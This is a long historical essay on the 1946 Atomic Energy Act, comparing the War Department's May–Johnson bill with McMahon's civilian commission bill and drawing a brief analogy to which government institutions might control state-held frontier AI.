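# Civilian or Military Control: The 1946 Atomic Energy Act and the Question of State-Held Frontier AI

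## The atomic program in 1945 and the question before Congress

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the US atomic program from the Army to a new civilian body, the US Atomic Energy Commission (the Commission). The Army had built the program in secret during the Second World War and used two of its bombs against Japan in August 1945. Congress then considered two rival bills. War Department lawyers drafted the May–Johnson bill of October 1945, which provided for a part-time commission and a powerful administrator who could be a serving officer. That December, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced the McMahon bill, S. 1717, which provided for a full-time commission closed to serving officers. Congress amended McMahon's bill, and President Harry Truman signed it on August 1, 1946. The dispute has some bearing on artificial intelligence, because a government that came to hold the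 most capable AI systems would face a similar choice among its own institutions.

### Why a bomb took an industry

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Few materials can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. Natural uranium cannot, because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238 and only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them using their difference in weight, which is three neutrons per atom. In gaseous diffusion, they pumped a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, each of which let the lighter molecules through slightly more easily. In the electromagnetic method, they sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the paths of the lighter atoms more, and collected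 the two streams separately. A single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235 this way, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's short history (Gosling 2010). A British committee estimated in 1941 that a bomb would need about ten kilograms.

A second route was to make plutonium in a reactor, which physicists then called a pile. Inside it, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and ends up as plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it, but this requires both reactors and a plant to handle their radioactive output. Plutonium and enriched uranium (uranium with a raised share of uranium-235) are the fissile materials of a bomb. Congress called them "fissionable material" in the 1946 Act.

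Both routes required enormous plants. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was a U-shaped complex half a mile long. The electromagnetic plant, a few valleys away, needed so much copper for its magnet coils that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury as a substitute. The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, occupied a reservation of nearly 400,000 acres. By the end of the war the program had cost about $2.2 billion. No university laboratory could have duplicated these plants, and whoever ran them decided how many bombs the country could have.

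### The Army's project and the people above it

Civilians ran the atomic program at first. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organized American science for the war, brought uranium research under his own committee in June 1940 and removed the military members from the group that oversaw it. Two years later he brought in the Army because the work was moving from laboratories to construction sites, the Army Corps of Engineers knew how to build, and a military service seemed best able to keep the work secret. The Corps set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942. In September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, in command of the whole effort, which became known as the Manhattan Project.

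Groves had civilians above him. A Military Policy Committee, with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's science office, supervised his work. A Top Policy Group set broad policy under the president. Its members were Bush, the Harvard president James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the only soldier.

Under Groves, contracted companies and universities did most of the work. Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant and Carbide and Carbon Chemicals the diffusion plant. DuPont ran Hanford until General Electric replaced it in 1946. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs. In its first report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) counted more than 5,000 direct employees of the Manhattan District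 at the end of 1946, including soldiers and civilians, and more than 50,000 employees of its contractors. The combined total had peaked at about 130,000 during the war. In practice, military control therefore meant that a fairly small group of officers set the schedules, budgets and security rules for a mostly civilian workforce.

The scientists disliked the security rules. Gosling calls secrecy "a constant irritant to the academic scientists", and it was so strict that many workers learned what they had been making only when the radio announced the bombing of Hiroshima. He also points out that, because of the secrecy, as long as the White House backed Groves, he got the money he needed and could make decisions worth hundreds of millions of dollars with little regard for ordinary politics.

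### Why wartime powers would not serve

The Manhattan District had operated "largely upon the wartime powers of the President", as the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1947. The Commission was still reviewing the District's arrangements one by one to fit them to peacetime law. The Secretary of War drew his special powers over contracts from an executive order of December 1941, and the War Production Board, a wartime agency, controlled the supply of uranium. No statute settled who should own the bombs, who could build a reactor, or how much of the new physics a professor could publish.

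Delay also weakened the atomic program, so even someone who cared only about military strength had reason to want a law quickly. Groves at first expected to hand everything to a largely civilian commission soon after the fighting stopped. The Department of Energy's online history of the project describes his policy in those months as one of "hold the line". He closed marginal plants and tried to keep his staff. By early 1946 he could see that the Army would be in charge for longer, so he began to make longer-range plans, even though they might limit a future commission's choices. Operating contracts were running out, and he extended most of them to the middle of 1947. The Hanford reactors were showing wear, and in March 1946 the Army put one on standby and cut the power of the other two. So many experienced people left Los Alamos that the Army concluded the laboratory could no longer keep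 the plutonium bomb, the more complex of the two designs, ready for use.

The War Department had started planning postwar atomic legislation before the public knew that the bomb existed. In May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, formed the Interim Committee. According to the Nuclear Museum, the name reflected the expectation that a permanent organization would replace it. The committee's assignment included wartime controls, publicity, postwar research and the legislation these would require, though historians mostly remember it for advising that the United States use the bomb on Japan without warning. Its eight members were civilians: Stimson, Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, the insurance executive George Harrison, and three men from the Navy and State Departments and the president's circle. Four physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised it.

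On July 19, 1945, three days after the first test explosion, the committee reviewed a draft bill by two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury. The draft reserved four of the future commission's nine seats for Army and Navy officers. According to the minutes of the Interim Committee (1945), Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall, a brigadier general, replied that the field was mainly military and that Congress would act faster on a bill that reflected this. Groves thought some members should have military experience but should not represent their services. Harrison proposed protecting the military's interest with a clause that would let the president turn the whole field over to the armed forces in war or threatened emergency. Officials who had worked together on the bomb were already arguing over who should sit on the commission months before the scientists took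 the dispute to the newspapers.

After revision, the committee's bill went to Truman in August and to Congress on October 3 as the May–Johnson bill. Truman sent a message the same day asking for legislation. He told reporters that a commission should control atomic energy so that it "may not become a monopoly" (*President's News Conference*, Truman Library). He presumably meant a private monopoly, since the bill would have kept the field firmly under government control.

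### Four meanings of "civilian control"

McMahon presented the choice before Congress as one between military and civilian control. That was good politics, but the May–Johnson bill also provided for civilian control in some senses of the phrase. Civilian control can mean at least four things, and an arrangement can satisfy one meaning without satisfying the others.

"Civilian control" can mean that civilians hold the offices. Truman used the phrase this way in a 1946 letter to McMahon, now at the Truman Library, when he wrote that the commission "should be composed exclusively of civilians". Bush and Conant had asked for the same the previous July.

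Civilian control can mean that a civilian agency runs the program, regardless of who works there. At midnight on December 31, 1946, the plants, laboratories and contracts passed from the War Department to the Atomic Energy Commission. Yet the Commission told the staff it inherited to carry on as before. It made Colonel Kenneth Nichols, until then the Army's district engineer, its acting deputy general manager, and it was looking for an officer to direct its Division of Military Application. The War Department, by contrast, had been a military department headed by a civilian, Stimson.

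A third meaning is custody, the physical possession of finished weapons or their nuclear parts. Truman's order of transfer gave the Commission "all atomic weapons and parts thereof" along with the factories. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from the historian Alex Wellerstein's reference project The President and the Bomb, distinguishes custody from the authority to order a weapon's use. From Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces had custody of nearly the whole stockpile but still could not use it without the president's direct or delegated authority.

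Finally, civilian control can mean that elected officials have the last word. The order for the atomic attacks on Japan, which Groves wrote and Stimson and Marshall issued, had made the dates depend on the weather. On August 10, 1945, after two bombs had been dropped and Japan had offered to surrender, Truman stopped a third attack. He did so even though the program was under little civilian control by the other three standards. A general ran it, it belonged to the War Department, and the Army had the bombs.

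Supporters of the May–Johnson bill could therefore say truthfully that civilians would remain in charge, even though opponents were also right that a general might be running the plants. In much of the 1946 argument, the two sides similarly failed to address each other's points.

### From Hiroshima to the Commission

Some senators acted before the administration did. According to *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), a Washington dispatch in New Zealand's Evening Post, by September 7, 1945, Senator Arthur Vandenberg had proposed a joint committee to investigate the bomb, and McMahon had introduced a first bill to put atomic energy under federal control and outlaw its private exploitation. Vandenberg's proposal failed, but McMahon obtained a special Senate committee and became its chairman.

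| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 6 and 9, 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Truman's announcement of the first attack makes the project public. |
| August 12, 1945 | The government releases the Smyth Report, a general technical account of the project. |
| August 14, 1945 | Japan surrenders. |
| October 3, 1945 | Truman asks Congress for atomic legislation. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduce the War Department's bill. |
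| October 9, 1945 | The House Military Affairs Committee hears Groves, Bush and Conant in support of it. |
| November 1945 | Atomic scientists form a federation to press for civilian control. |
| December 20, 1945 | McMahon introduces S. 1717. |
| January 1946 | Hearings on the McMahon bill begin. |
| February 2, 1946 | Truman writes to McMahon in favor of an all-civilian commission. |
| February 16, 1946 | News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada breaks while senators are at work on the bill. |
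| June 1, 1946 | The Senate passes the amended McMahon bill by voice vote. |
| July 20, 1946 | The House passes its version, 265 to 79. |
| July 26, 1946 | Both houses agree on a compromise text. |
| August 1, 1946 | Truman signs the 1946 Act. |
| October 28, 1946 | Truman names the five commissioners, with David Lilienthal as chairman. |
| November 13, 1946 | The Commission holds its first formal meeting. |
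| January 1, 1947 | The Commission takes over from the Manhattan District. |

The Army kept running the program on a wartime footing for the sixteen months between the surrender and the last entry, because nobody else had the legal authority to run it.

### The same question for AI

The government had paid for the atomic program and owned the bombs, so the question before Congress in 1945 was who within the government should control the program, not whether the government should hold it.

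Private companies, by contrast, have built most frontier AI, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given time. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. State-held frontier AI is a frontier model whose weights a government owns or whose use it directs. This includes a model that a government trains itself or takes over from a company, and one that stays on a company's machines while officials direct what it does.

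People disagree about whether any state should hold such a model. If one did, it would have to decide who within its government should control it. Each of the four meanings of civilian control in the atomic case has a counterpart here. The officials in charge could be civilians or officers, and their agency could be a defense ministry or a body outside it. The weights could be stored on military servers or civilian ones. The president alone could have the authority to order a particular use, or the law could require someone else's consent. If a general ran the program and the model was on a military server, but the president had sole authority over its use, civilian control would exist in the same sense that it did under Truman on August 10, 1945.

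## The War Department's case for the May–Johnson bill

The plan behind the May–Johnson bill came from civilians. In July 1944, a year before the first test explosion, Vannevar Bush and James Conant worked out a proposal for peacetime atomic legislation with Irvin Stewart, an administrator in Bush's science office. They proposed a twelve-member commission appointed by the president, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*. Conant submitted the proposal to Secretary of War Stimson that September. In June 1945 the Interim Committee asked one of its members, Stimson's assistant George Harrison, to prepare a bill, and Harrison gave the drafting to Kenneth Royall and William Marbury.

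### From the draft to the bill

Royall and Marbury reduced the commission to nine members, four of them officers, and modeled the organization on the Manhattan Project. The commissioners would set policy, as a group of senior men had during the war, and a full-time administrator would fill Groves's role. Bush and Conant had been among those senior men and had seen this arrangement produce a bomb in under three years, so they had some reason to trust it. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had worked as subordinates under it and knew it mainly through the Army's security rules.

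Bush and Conant objected to other parts of the draft besides the officers' seats. According to the Interim Committee's minutes for July 19, Conant worried about the sweeping powers over research. He wanted a measurable limit below which university laboratories could use fissile material freely, and Karl Compton suggested defining it by the energy an experiment released. Bush thought the censorship provisions were too broad. He wanted the law to permit any publication that did not endanger national security, and to state that the commission would normally rely on universities for basic research. The other members largely agreed and asked two lieutenants to redraft the bill. Both were lawyers from the Manhattan District, Groves's organization, whose successor the bill would establish.

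After Hiroshima the drafters could consult more widely, and they took advice from the attorney general, the Army's Judge Advocate General and Bush's office. When the draft circulated among the affected agencies in August, only the State Department objected, because it was still trying to negotiate an international agreement on atomic energy. On October 3 Andrew May introduced the bill in the House as H.R. 4280, and Edwin Johnson introduced it in the Senate as S. 1463.

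Truman's message to Congress that day (Truman Library, 1945) covered much of the same ground. He asked for a commission that would control the government's plants and its stocks of atomic materials, buy or condemn further deposits, license peacetime uses, and write security regulations backed by penalties. He conceded that all this "may seem drastic and far reaching", and he wanted the commission to interfere as little as possible with private research and enterprise. Historians treat the message as an endorsement of the May–Johnson bill, and in effect it was one. But Truman named no bill in it and did not say whether officers could sit on the commission or run its staff, which left him free to change his position on the issue that caused the most trouble.

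### How the commission would have worked

The nine commissioners would have served part-time. The Interim Committee wanted to pay them by the day rather than give them a salary, to make the positions less open to political pressure. Royall and Marbury also set no fixed terms and limited the president's power to remove a commissioner. Four boards, open only to people with technical qualifications, would have advised the commission on military applications, industrial uses, research and medicine.

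A full-time administrator and a deputy would have run the program. In July the Interim Committee had suggested salaries of about $15,000 and $12,000. Groves had asked that the administrator follow general rules set by the commission but not need its approval for individual decisions. Under the bill, serving officers could hold both posts. The administrator also had to keep the deputy fully informed, which led critics to suspect that the Army intended to supply the administrator and the Navy the deputy. The historian Stephanie Hinnershitz, however, writes in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that the drafters meant both posts for civilians and that the president could appoint officers only after declaring a threat to security.

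The bill would have given the commission very wide powers. The commission would have had sole custody of the raw materials, plants, technical information, patents and contracts connected with making fissile material. It could have acquired property, run its own facilities, done its own research and regulated everyone else's. The power to regulate research mattered to university physicists because many of their experiments would need at least a little fissile material, which they could have obtained and used only on the commission's terms.

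The commission would also have managed its own security, administration and audits. The Interim Committee modeled the commission's finances on those of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power agency. The commission would answer to the General Accounting Office, which audited spending for Congress, but it could withhold the details of some expenses by certifying that they were necessary in the national interest. Bush added that scientists, engineers and lawyers on the staff should be exempt from civil service rules.

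Anyone who broke the security rules faced up to ten years in prison and a fine of $10,000, though historians disagree about these figures. Gosling puts the fine at $100,000, and Hinnershitz gives the penalty as $100,000 or five years. In all three versions, a professor who talked too freely about his work risked prison.

### The case its defenders made

Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War in September, urged the House Military Affairs Committee on October 9 to act quickly. According to a photograph caption at the Truman Library (1945), he said that atomic energy was too big for any one government agency to handle and that the War Department wanted to be relieved of it. His testimony makes it unlikely that the department was determined to keep the program, but the bill he supported would have allowed its officers to go on doing the work.

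Groves made a similar case to McMahon's committee on November 28, in an opening statement printed in the hearings of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). By then the May–Johnson bill was in trouble, and he did not mention it by name. He asked for a commission "independent of any existing Government agency", with complete authority over the field, subject only to Congress and the president. He did not ask for officers to have seats on it. He said the War Department would "always have a vital interest" in military uses, and that the Army could help with administration and operations. He also said that the people who had learned the work during the war, both civilian and military, should stay for as long as they were useful.

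His most urgent point was continuity. "We are daily losing key people", he told the senators, and he could not offer them acceptable terms to stay until Congress settled a policy. Truman had given the same warning in his October message, writing that many were thinking of leaving largely because they did not know what national policy would be. The Army's troubles at Los Alamos in early 1946 confirmed the warning. But almost any statute would have ended the uncertainty, so the danger of delay was a reason to pass a law soon and no particular reason to prefer a part-time commission or to let an officer be administrator.

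The witnesses also appealed to national security. Bush told the House committee that in a "nationalistic world" every people would try to catch up in anything as powerful as atomic energy, and that "the present state of world affairs demands a strong United States". Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University, said that "the war is not over, only the military phase of it". Groves, Bush and Conant defended the commission's sweeping powers as necessary and said that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power. Groves added in November that the country would need domestic control whatever international agreement it might later reach, so Congress had no reason to wait for one.

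This argument was stronger than its critics tended to allow, since anyone who obtained enough fissile material would be most of the way to building a bomb. But it did not sharply divide the two camps, because McMahon also wanted federal control, as his September bill had shown. On security, they mostly disagreed about how much scientists could publish and what penalties they would face for publishing too much.

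Groves favored part-time commissioners because he thought the country could get more eminent people if it asked for only part of their time. He objected to McMahon's bill partly because it required full-time service, and also because he thought its security provisions were weak and it gave the military too small a role. Conant, for example, had advised on the bomb throughout the war while remaining president of Harvard, and a full-time requirement would have made him choose between the two. Industrial executives would have faced a similar choice.

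Eminent people who come to Washington for occasional meetings depend on what the full-time staff tell them. This had mattered less during the war, because everyone involved had the same aim and deadline. A peacetime commission would have to decide how to divide scarce material between bombs and research, or how much physics to release. An administrator with his own views could strongly influence such decisions by choosing what to put before the members. Groves's request that the administrator not need approval for individual decisions would have given the administrator even more freedom.

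Royall and Marbury wanted experts to control the field with as little political interference as possible. The part-time posts, daily pay, limits on removal, technically qualified boards and freedom to withhold details of spending all served that purpose. This approach had some merit in 1945, when very few members of Congress understood the subject and a president might have been tempted to fill the commission with political friends. But it would also have left elected officials with few ways to correct the experts if they went wrong.

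Gosling reports that three leading physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, J. Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable. All three had served on the scientific panel that advised the Interim Committee. In July the committee had proposed asking the panel how many people and how much money the country should plan for in a postwar research program, and no such program could start without a body to pay for it. The three were also used to dealing with the project's leaders, which probably made the bill's broad powers look less threatening to them than to a junior physicist in Chicago.

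Their acceptance is good evidence that a well-informed scientist could find the bill tolerable. It is weaker evidence about the text itself if they partly trusted the people who had prepared it. The text mattered because the law would still be in force after Bush and Conant were gone.

### Whether it was a military bill

The historian Vincent Jones (1985), in *Manhattan*, the Army's official history of the project, pointed out that the May–Johnson bill also provided for civilian control. Wellerstein, in The President and the Bomb, puts more weight on the bill's origins. The Army endorsed the bill and helped draft it, and Congress and eventually Truman rejected it for giving the military too much power. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, and which fits better depends on the clause of the bill.

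The commission's composition supports Jones's view. Even if all four of Royall's officers had taken their seats, civilians would have held five of the nine votes. The Interim Committee had also agreed that no member should represent a particular agency. That rule would have been hard to enforce, since an officer who expected to return to his service would have had reason to stay in its favor, but he would still have needed civilian votes to win. The board for military applications was one of four boards, and it could only advise.

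The May–Johnson bill would have transferred the plants and materials from the War Department to a separate agency, as the 1946 Act eventually did. It was less clear who would keep the finished bombs. In remarks now at the Truman Library, Truman told reporters that his message to Congress dealt with control for peacetime purposes and that he would take up control for wartime use later. Whether the military should hold the weapons was hardly part of the public argument in October 1945, although it later became one of the hardest questions.

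The clauses on the administrator and deputy strongly support the charge of military control. Officers could have held the only two full-time posts at the top of the organization, with nine part-time commissioners above them. If Groves or someone like him had become administrator, the daily running of the plants and laboratories would have changed very little. Defenders could answer that the bill permitted officers in these posts but did not require them, and, if Hinnershitz's reading is right, permitted them only in an emergency. But the suspicion was reasonable, because the drafters had deliberately kept the possibility open and had copied the rest of the structure from a project that a general ran.

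The commission, not the Army, would have written and enforced the bill's secrecy rules. Time nevertheless reported that the emphasis on secrecy seemed to scientists to reflect an Army view of the atom as primarily a weapon. They may well have been right that this outlook came from the Army, but nine civilians could have enforced the same rules just as strictly, so barring officers from every post would not have helped a professor who wanted to publish.

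The bill was weakest on whether elected officials would have the final say. Groves described a commission subject to Congress and the president, but the president could not easily have removed its members, so he would have had trouble making them follow his policy. Scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge complained in their petition to the House committee that neither the commission nor the administrator was responsible to the president or anyone else in making policy, and that both would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review" because they could use their own security rules to hide what they had done. The scientists also objected that the bill urged the commission to promote science and the general welfare but gave no way to enforce this. Conant and Bush, two of the bill's chief defenders, had wanted something similar in July, when they asked for firmer protection of research.

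This was a better objection than the more famous one, that the bill meant military control. An insulated commission with secret rules and a powerful administrator would have been hard for voters to control even if the administrator had been a civilian. But the charge of military control was much easier to explain to the public, and the clause allowing officers to serve made it true enough to persuade people.

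### The October hearings

May's handling of the bill damaged it at least as much as any of its clauses did. He chaired the Military Affairs Committee, had the bill referred there at once, and planned a single day of public hearings, on October 9. Edward Condon, Leo Szilard and Harold Urey, scientists who had worked on the wartime project, called the one-day limit a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", and the Chicago Sun accused the War Department in a headline of trying to railroad the bill through Congress.

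The department had a real reason to hurry, because its people were leaving. But it had been working on the bill since June, and it proposed to give everyone else one day to examine it. Scientists who already suspected that the Army meant to keep its hold on the field took the schedule as further evidence. As their campaign gained public support, May gave way and added a second day of hearings, October 18, when Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson testified that the bill was too stringent and would keep young scientists out of the field. The printed record of both days, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic power. Atomic energy, hearings* (1945), is 141 pages long.

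Accounts differ on whether other government agencies approved the bill. Gosling writes that the affected agencies approved it before Truman asked for its passage. Hinnershitz writes that no agency had approved it, including the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, and that this surprised many people. Possibly the agencies commented on the draft in August but the final text never went through the usual clearance. Either way, critics could say that the War Department had written a law for the whole government with little outside review.

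May's committee reported a version of the bill numbered H.R. 4566. The catalogue entry for the report, House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945), shows that it included minority views, so the committee was divided. The full House never passed the bill, although Hinnershitz describes it as passing easily there.

The bill had stalled in the Senate on the first day. The Senate normally refers a new bill to a standing committee, and the obvious choice was the Military Affairs Committee, where Johnson was a senior member. The Congressional Record (1945) for October 3 shows that S. 1463 was instead "ordered to lie on the table", where it could wait indefinitely. Gosling credits Arthur Vandenberg with holding it up through a parliamentary maneuver. Sending the bill to Military Affairs would have settled the question of jurisdiction against the joint committee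 that Vandenberg had proposed in September.

The delay gave McMahon time to obtain his special Senate committee, which took over atomic energy legislation in the Senate from the military committee. Vandenberg and Johnson both sat on the new committee. Its scientific adviser was Condon, who had protested against May's one-day hearing. When Groves testified in November, both the committee's chairman and its scientific adviser opposed the bill his department had sponsored.

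### Truman's change of mind

Truman withdrew his support for the bill late in 1945. In an analysis for Truman, John Snyder, the director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, faulted the bill for putting too little emphasis on research into peaceful uses and argued that a good law would rest on scientific ideas and expertise. Hinnershitz concludes that the testimony and the public outcry persuaded Truman that the bill clashed with expert opinion. Gosling gives a more political account, in which Truman dropped the bill as support for it eroded.

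These explanations are compatible. By November the bill was stuck in the Senate, and many of the scientists the program needed were campaigning against it. The War Department had argued for quick passage to keep the staff together, but the bill was now achieving neither aim. Truman also gave up little by abandoning it, since he had asked in October for a commission with wide powers and could still get one.

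When Truman wrote to McMahon in February 1946 to ask for an all-civilian commission, he presented the change as the result of further study. In the letter, now at the Truman Library, he explained that he had since received more technical information and heard the public opinion expressed at the hearings, and could now recommend "in greater detail than before" what the law should contain. He did not say that he had been wrong in October, and did not need to, because his October message had not addressed whether officers could serve.

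## The scientists' and McMahon's case for a civilian commission

Atomic scientists began to organize before they had seen the War Department's bill. In September 1945, less than two weeks before Andrew May introduced it, the University of Chicago held a conference on controlling atomic energy. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, led a working group there. In his notes on the meeting, Szilard (1945) named twelve people who had joined him, including the physicist Edward Condon and the sociologists Edward Shils and Louis Wirth.

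Chicago was a likely place for this to start because the university's Metallurgical Laboratory had solved its main wartime problems well before Los Alamos did, so its staff had time to discuss what should happen after the war. According to the CERN Courier, they tried to warn policy makers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret and that many countries could build one if they got fissile material.

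### How the campaign grew

The May–Johnson bill gave these scientists a specific proposal to oppose. Time's *The Guilty Men* described them rushing from their laboratories to write to Congress and talk to the press. A few were so sure that nationalizing atomic research would be a disaster that they talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Szilard and others met a group of representatives in Washington. Harold Urey, the chemist who discovered heavy hydrogen, called for a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons. Helen Gahagan Douglas of California, one of their allies in the House, said that "the American people must know more before their representatives act".

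Local groups at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other sites joined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945, and renamed it the Federation of American Scientists in January 1946. It had a small office in Washington and one secretary. Its members had almost no political experience, but they knew far more about atomic energy than the legislators did, and reporters wanted to hear from them.

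They did not speak for every atomic scientist. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the best known of them, half-heartedly supported the May–Johnson bill, according to Time's *Terribly More Terrible*, but insisted that its idea of total control should not be the "pattern for the future".

The scientists also needed help writing a law. Edward Levi, a law professor at Chicago and later US attorney general, advised them. James Newman and Byron Miller did much of the drafting of what became McMahon's bill. Miller was a Chicago law graduate who worked in the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, according to SNAC's *Byron S. Miller Papers 1941-1946*, an archival catalogue entry. Newman came from the same office, whose director, John Snyder, gave Truman the critical analysis of the May–Johnson bill. The campaign therefore had allies inside the administration, which may help explain why Truman dropped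 a bill that his Secretary of War was defending.

Civic organizations broadened the campaign's public support. Stephanie Hinnershitz's National WWII Museum article lists supporters including the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labor federation. An Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy brought such allies together. Some of this support probably came late. Around December 1, 1945, the General Federation's board adopted a long set of resolutions, which it sent to Congress, on subjects from price control to the opium trade. None dealt with who should control atomic energy, and the only one to mention the bomb concerned military training.

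### McMahon's committee and his bill

The Senate created the Special Committee on Atomic Energy on October 22, 1945. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) lists its eleven members. McMahon, the chairman, was in his first year as a senator. The other Democrats were Richard Russell, Edwin Johnson, Tom Connally, Harry Byrd and Millard Tydings, and the Republicans were Arthur Vandenberg, Warren Austin, Eugene Millikin, Bourke Hickenlooper and Thomas Hart, a retired admiral. McMahon had a sympathetic staff, with Condon as scientific adviser and Newman as special assistant. But Johnson had sponsored the rival bill, and several other members were much more senior than McMahon, so McMahon could not assume the committee would follow him.

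The committee spent most of its first two months learning the physics and hearing witnesses. On December 20 McMahon introduced S. 1717. The Congressional Record (1945) lists him as its only sponsor and shows that the Senate referred it to his own committee. That referral avoided the question of jurisdiction that had held up Johnson's bill. The committee's printed hearings on S. 1717, *Atomic energy act of 1946* (Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946), run from January 25 to February 27.

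| | May–Johnson bill | McMahon bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time | Five, full-time |
| Serving officers | Could be administrator or deputy administrator | No exemption from the existing ban on officers in civil posts |
| Finished weapons | Custody left unclear | In the commission's custody |
| Scientific information | Under the commission's security rules, with prison terms for violations | Basic science free to circulate, with liberal release of related technical information |

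An 1870 law already barred Army officers on active service from holding civil office, so McMahon did not need a special clause to exclude them. The May–Johnson bill would have made an exception for its two top staff posts. McMahon's bill made none, though a retired officer could still have served.

The clauses on information were the most generous part of the bill. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a short history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, quotes them. One of the bill's stated purposes was a program for "the free dissemination of basic scientific information", with "maximum liberality" toward related technical information. Section 9 provided that basic scientific information "may be freely disseminated". These clauses are good evidence for Wellerstein's claim in *The President and the Bomb* that the bill in its first form represented the views of the Manhattan Project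 scientists.

Groves objected to full-time service, weak security and the military's small role, and he wanted the armed forces to have custody of the weapons, according to *The McMahon Bill*, a chapter of the Department of Energy's history. The case for a civilian commission rested on four premises, and his objections bear on three of them.

### Atomic energy has peaceful uses

Atomic energy had uses besides bombs, which weakened the Army's claim to run it. A reactor's heat could drive an electrical generator, and doctors and biologists could use the radioactive materials it produced. Scientists were uneasy that the May–Johnson bill mentioned such uses only vaguely. They feared that a commission under military influence would keep treating atomic energy as a weapon, because the law would not require it to do otherwise.

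Kenneth Royall had given the War Department's answer in July, when he told the Interim Committee that the field was mainly military. This was clearly true in 1945, when the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford existed to make bomb material and no reactor supplied electricity. The May–Johnson bill also provided for advisory boards on industry, research and medicine, so its drafters had considered the other uses.

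McMahon's supporters could reply that Congress was designing an institution to last for decades. Reactors and laboratories needed the same scarce material as bombs. If military officers decided how to divide it, peaceful uses would probably get only what the armed forces could spare. To prevent this, McMahon's bill directed the development of atomic energy toward public welfare, a higher standard of living, free competition and world peace.

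That reply explains why a law should protect peaceful uses, but it is less convincing as an argument that civilians would pursue them, because a civilian commission would face the same shortage of material and the same demand for bombs. McMahon's side also accepted wording that put all these goals below "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". Civilian commissioners who took those words seriously could properly have put bombs first, and commercial nuclear power took another decade to arrive.

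### Military secrecy slows science

During the war, Groves divided the project into compartments, so people generally learned only what their jobs required. Physicists thought this wasteful. Scientists who are stuck on a problem often solve it by talking to someone working on a different one, and colleagues find mistakes that the author of a calculation missed. Oppenheimer accepted that some secrecy was necessary, but he told Congress that the gossip of scientists who "chew the rag" was "the lifeblood of physics".

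The Chicago scientists added that secrecy would bring little benefit. Any competent physicist could rediscover the facts of nature the bomb depended on, and the government had published a general account of the project in August. Douglas, who sponsored McMahon's bill in the House, later argued that the American lead in weapons was bound to be temporary, but that open research could keep the country ahead in science.

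Groves's complaint about weak security had some merit. Even if other countries were certain to build a bomb eventually, published information could help them build it sooner. Much of the project's years of work had gone into engineering problems, such as making a barrier for the diffusion plant that would not clog or corrode, and a foreign government could not find the solutions in a physics textbook.

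The bill partly addressed this by treating basic science differently from related technical information, but the line between them was hard to draw. For example, how readily a plutonium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it is a basic fact of physics that a bomb designer also needs to know. McMahon's language would have left the commission to decide many such cases, and Groves had reason to expect a commission told to be liberal with information to release more than he would have.

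Szilard did not oppose secrecy on principle. In 1934 he applied for a British patent that described the laws of a nuclear chain reaction. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) that he did not want it published, because he knew what a chain reaction could lead to, and that the only way to keep it secret was to assign it to the government. In 1936, nine years before he campaigned against the War Department's bill, he gave it to the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, and it stayed secret until 1949. In 1945 he objected to how much the government would keep secret in peacetime and to who would decide.

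The scientists got this premise into the draft bill, but Congress removed section 9 entirely before the bill passed, as suspicion of the Soviet Union grew.

### An armed service should not set policy for its own decisive weapon

McMahon's supporters could appeal to an old American distrust of standing armies. The people who ran the atomic program would have to recommend how many bombs to build, how much material to leave for research, and whether to offer to give up the weapon. An armed service has a stake in the answers, because its budget and importance depend on them. In the winter of 1945–46, the Army Air Forces were already pressing for a leading role in a planned atomic test against ships, so that the Navy would not have the test to itself.

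Whoever runs a weapons program also supplies much of the information that others use to judge it. On November 28, for example, at a hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, senators asked Groves about reports from Japan that people had sickened and died of radiation days after the explosions. He replied that only people exposed at the instant of the explosion had suffered radiation injuries and that the number of such casualties was "relatively small". Doctors had told him, he said, that radiation was "a very pleasant way to die". McMahon remarked that the War Department kept stressing this point, and asked whether the department felt it would have been morally wrong if radiation had done more harm. Groves said he had no such feeling about anything that shortened the war.

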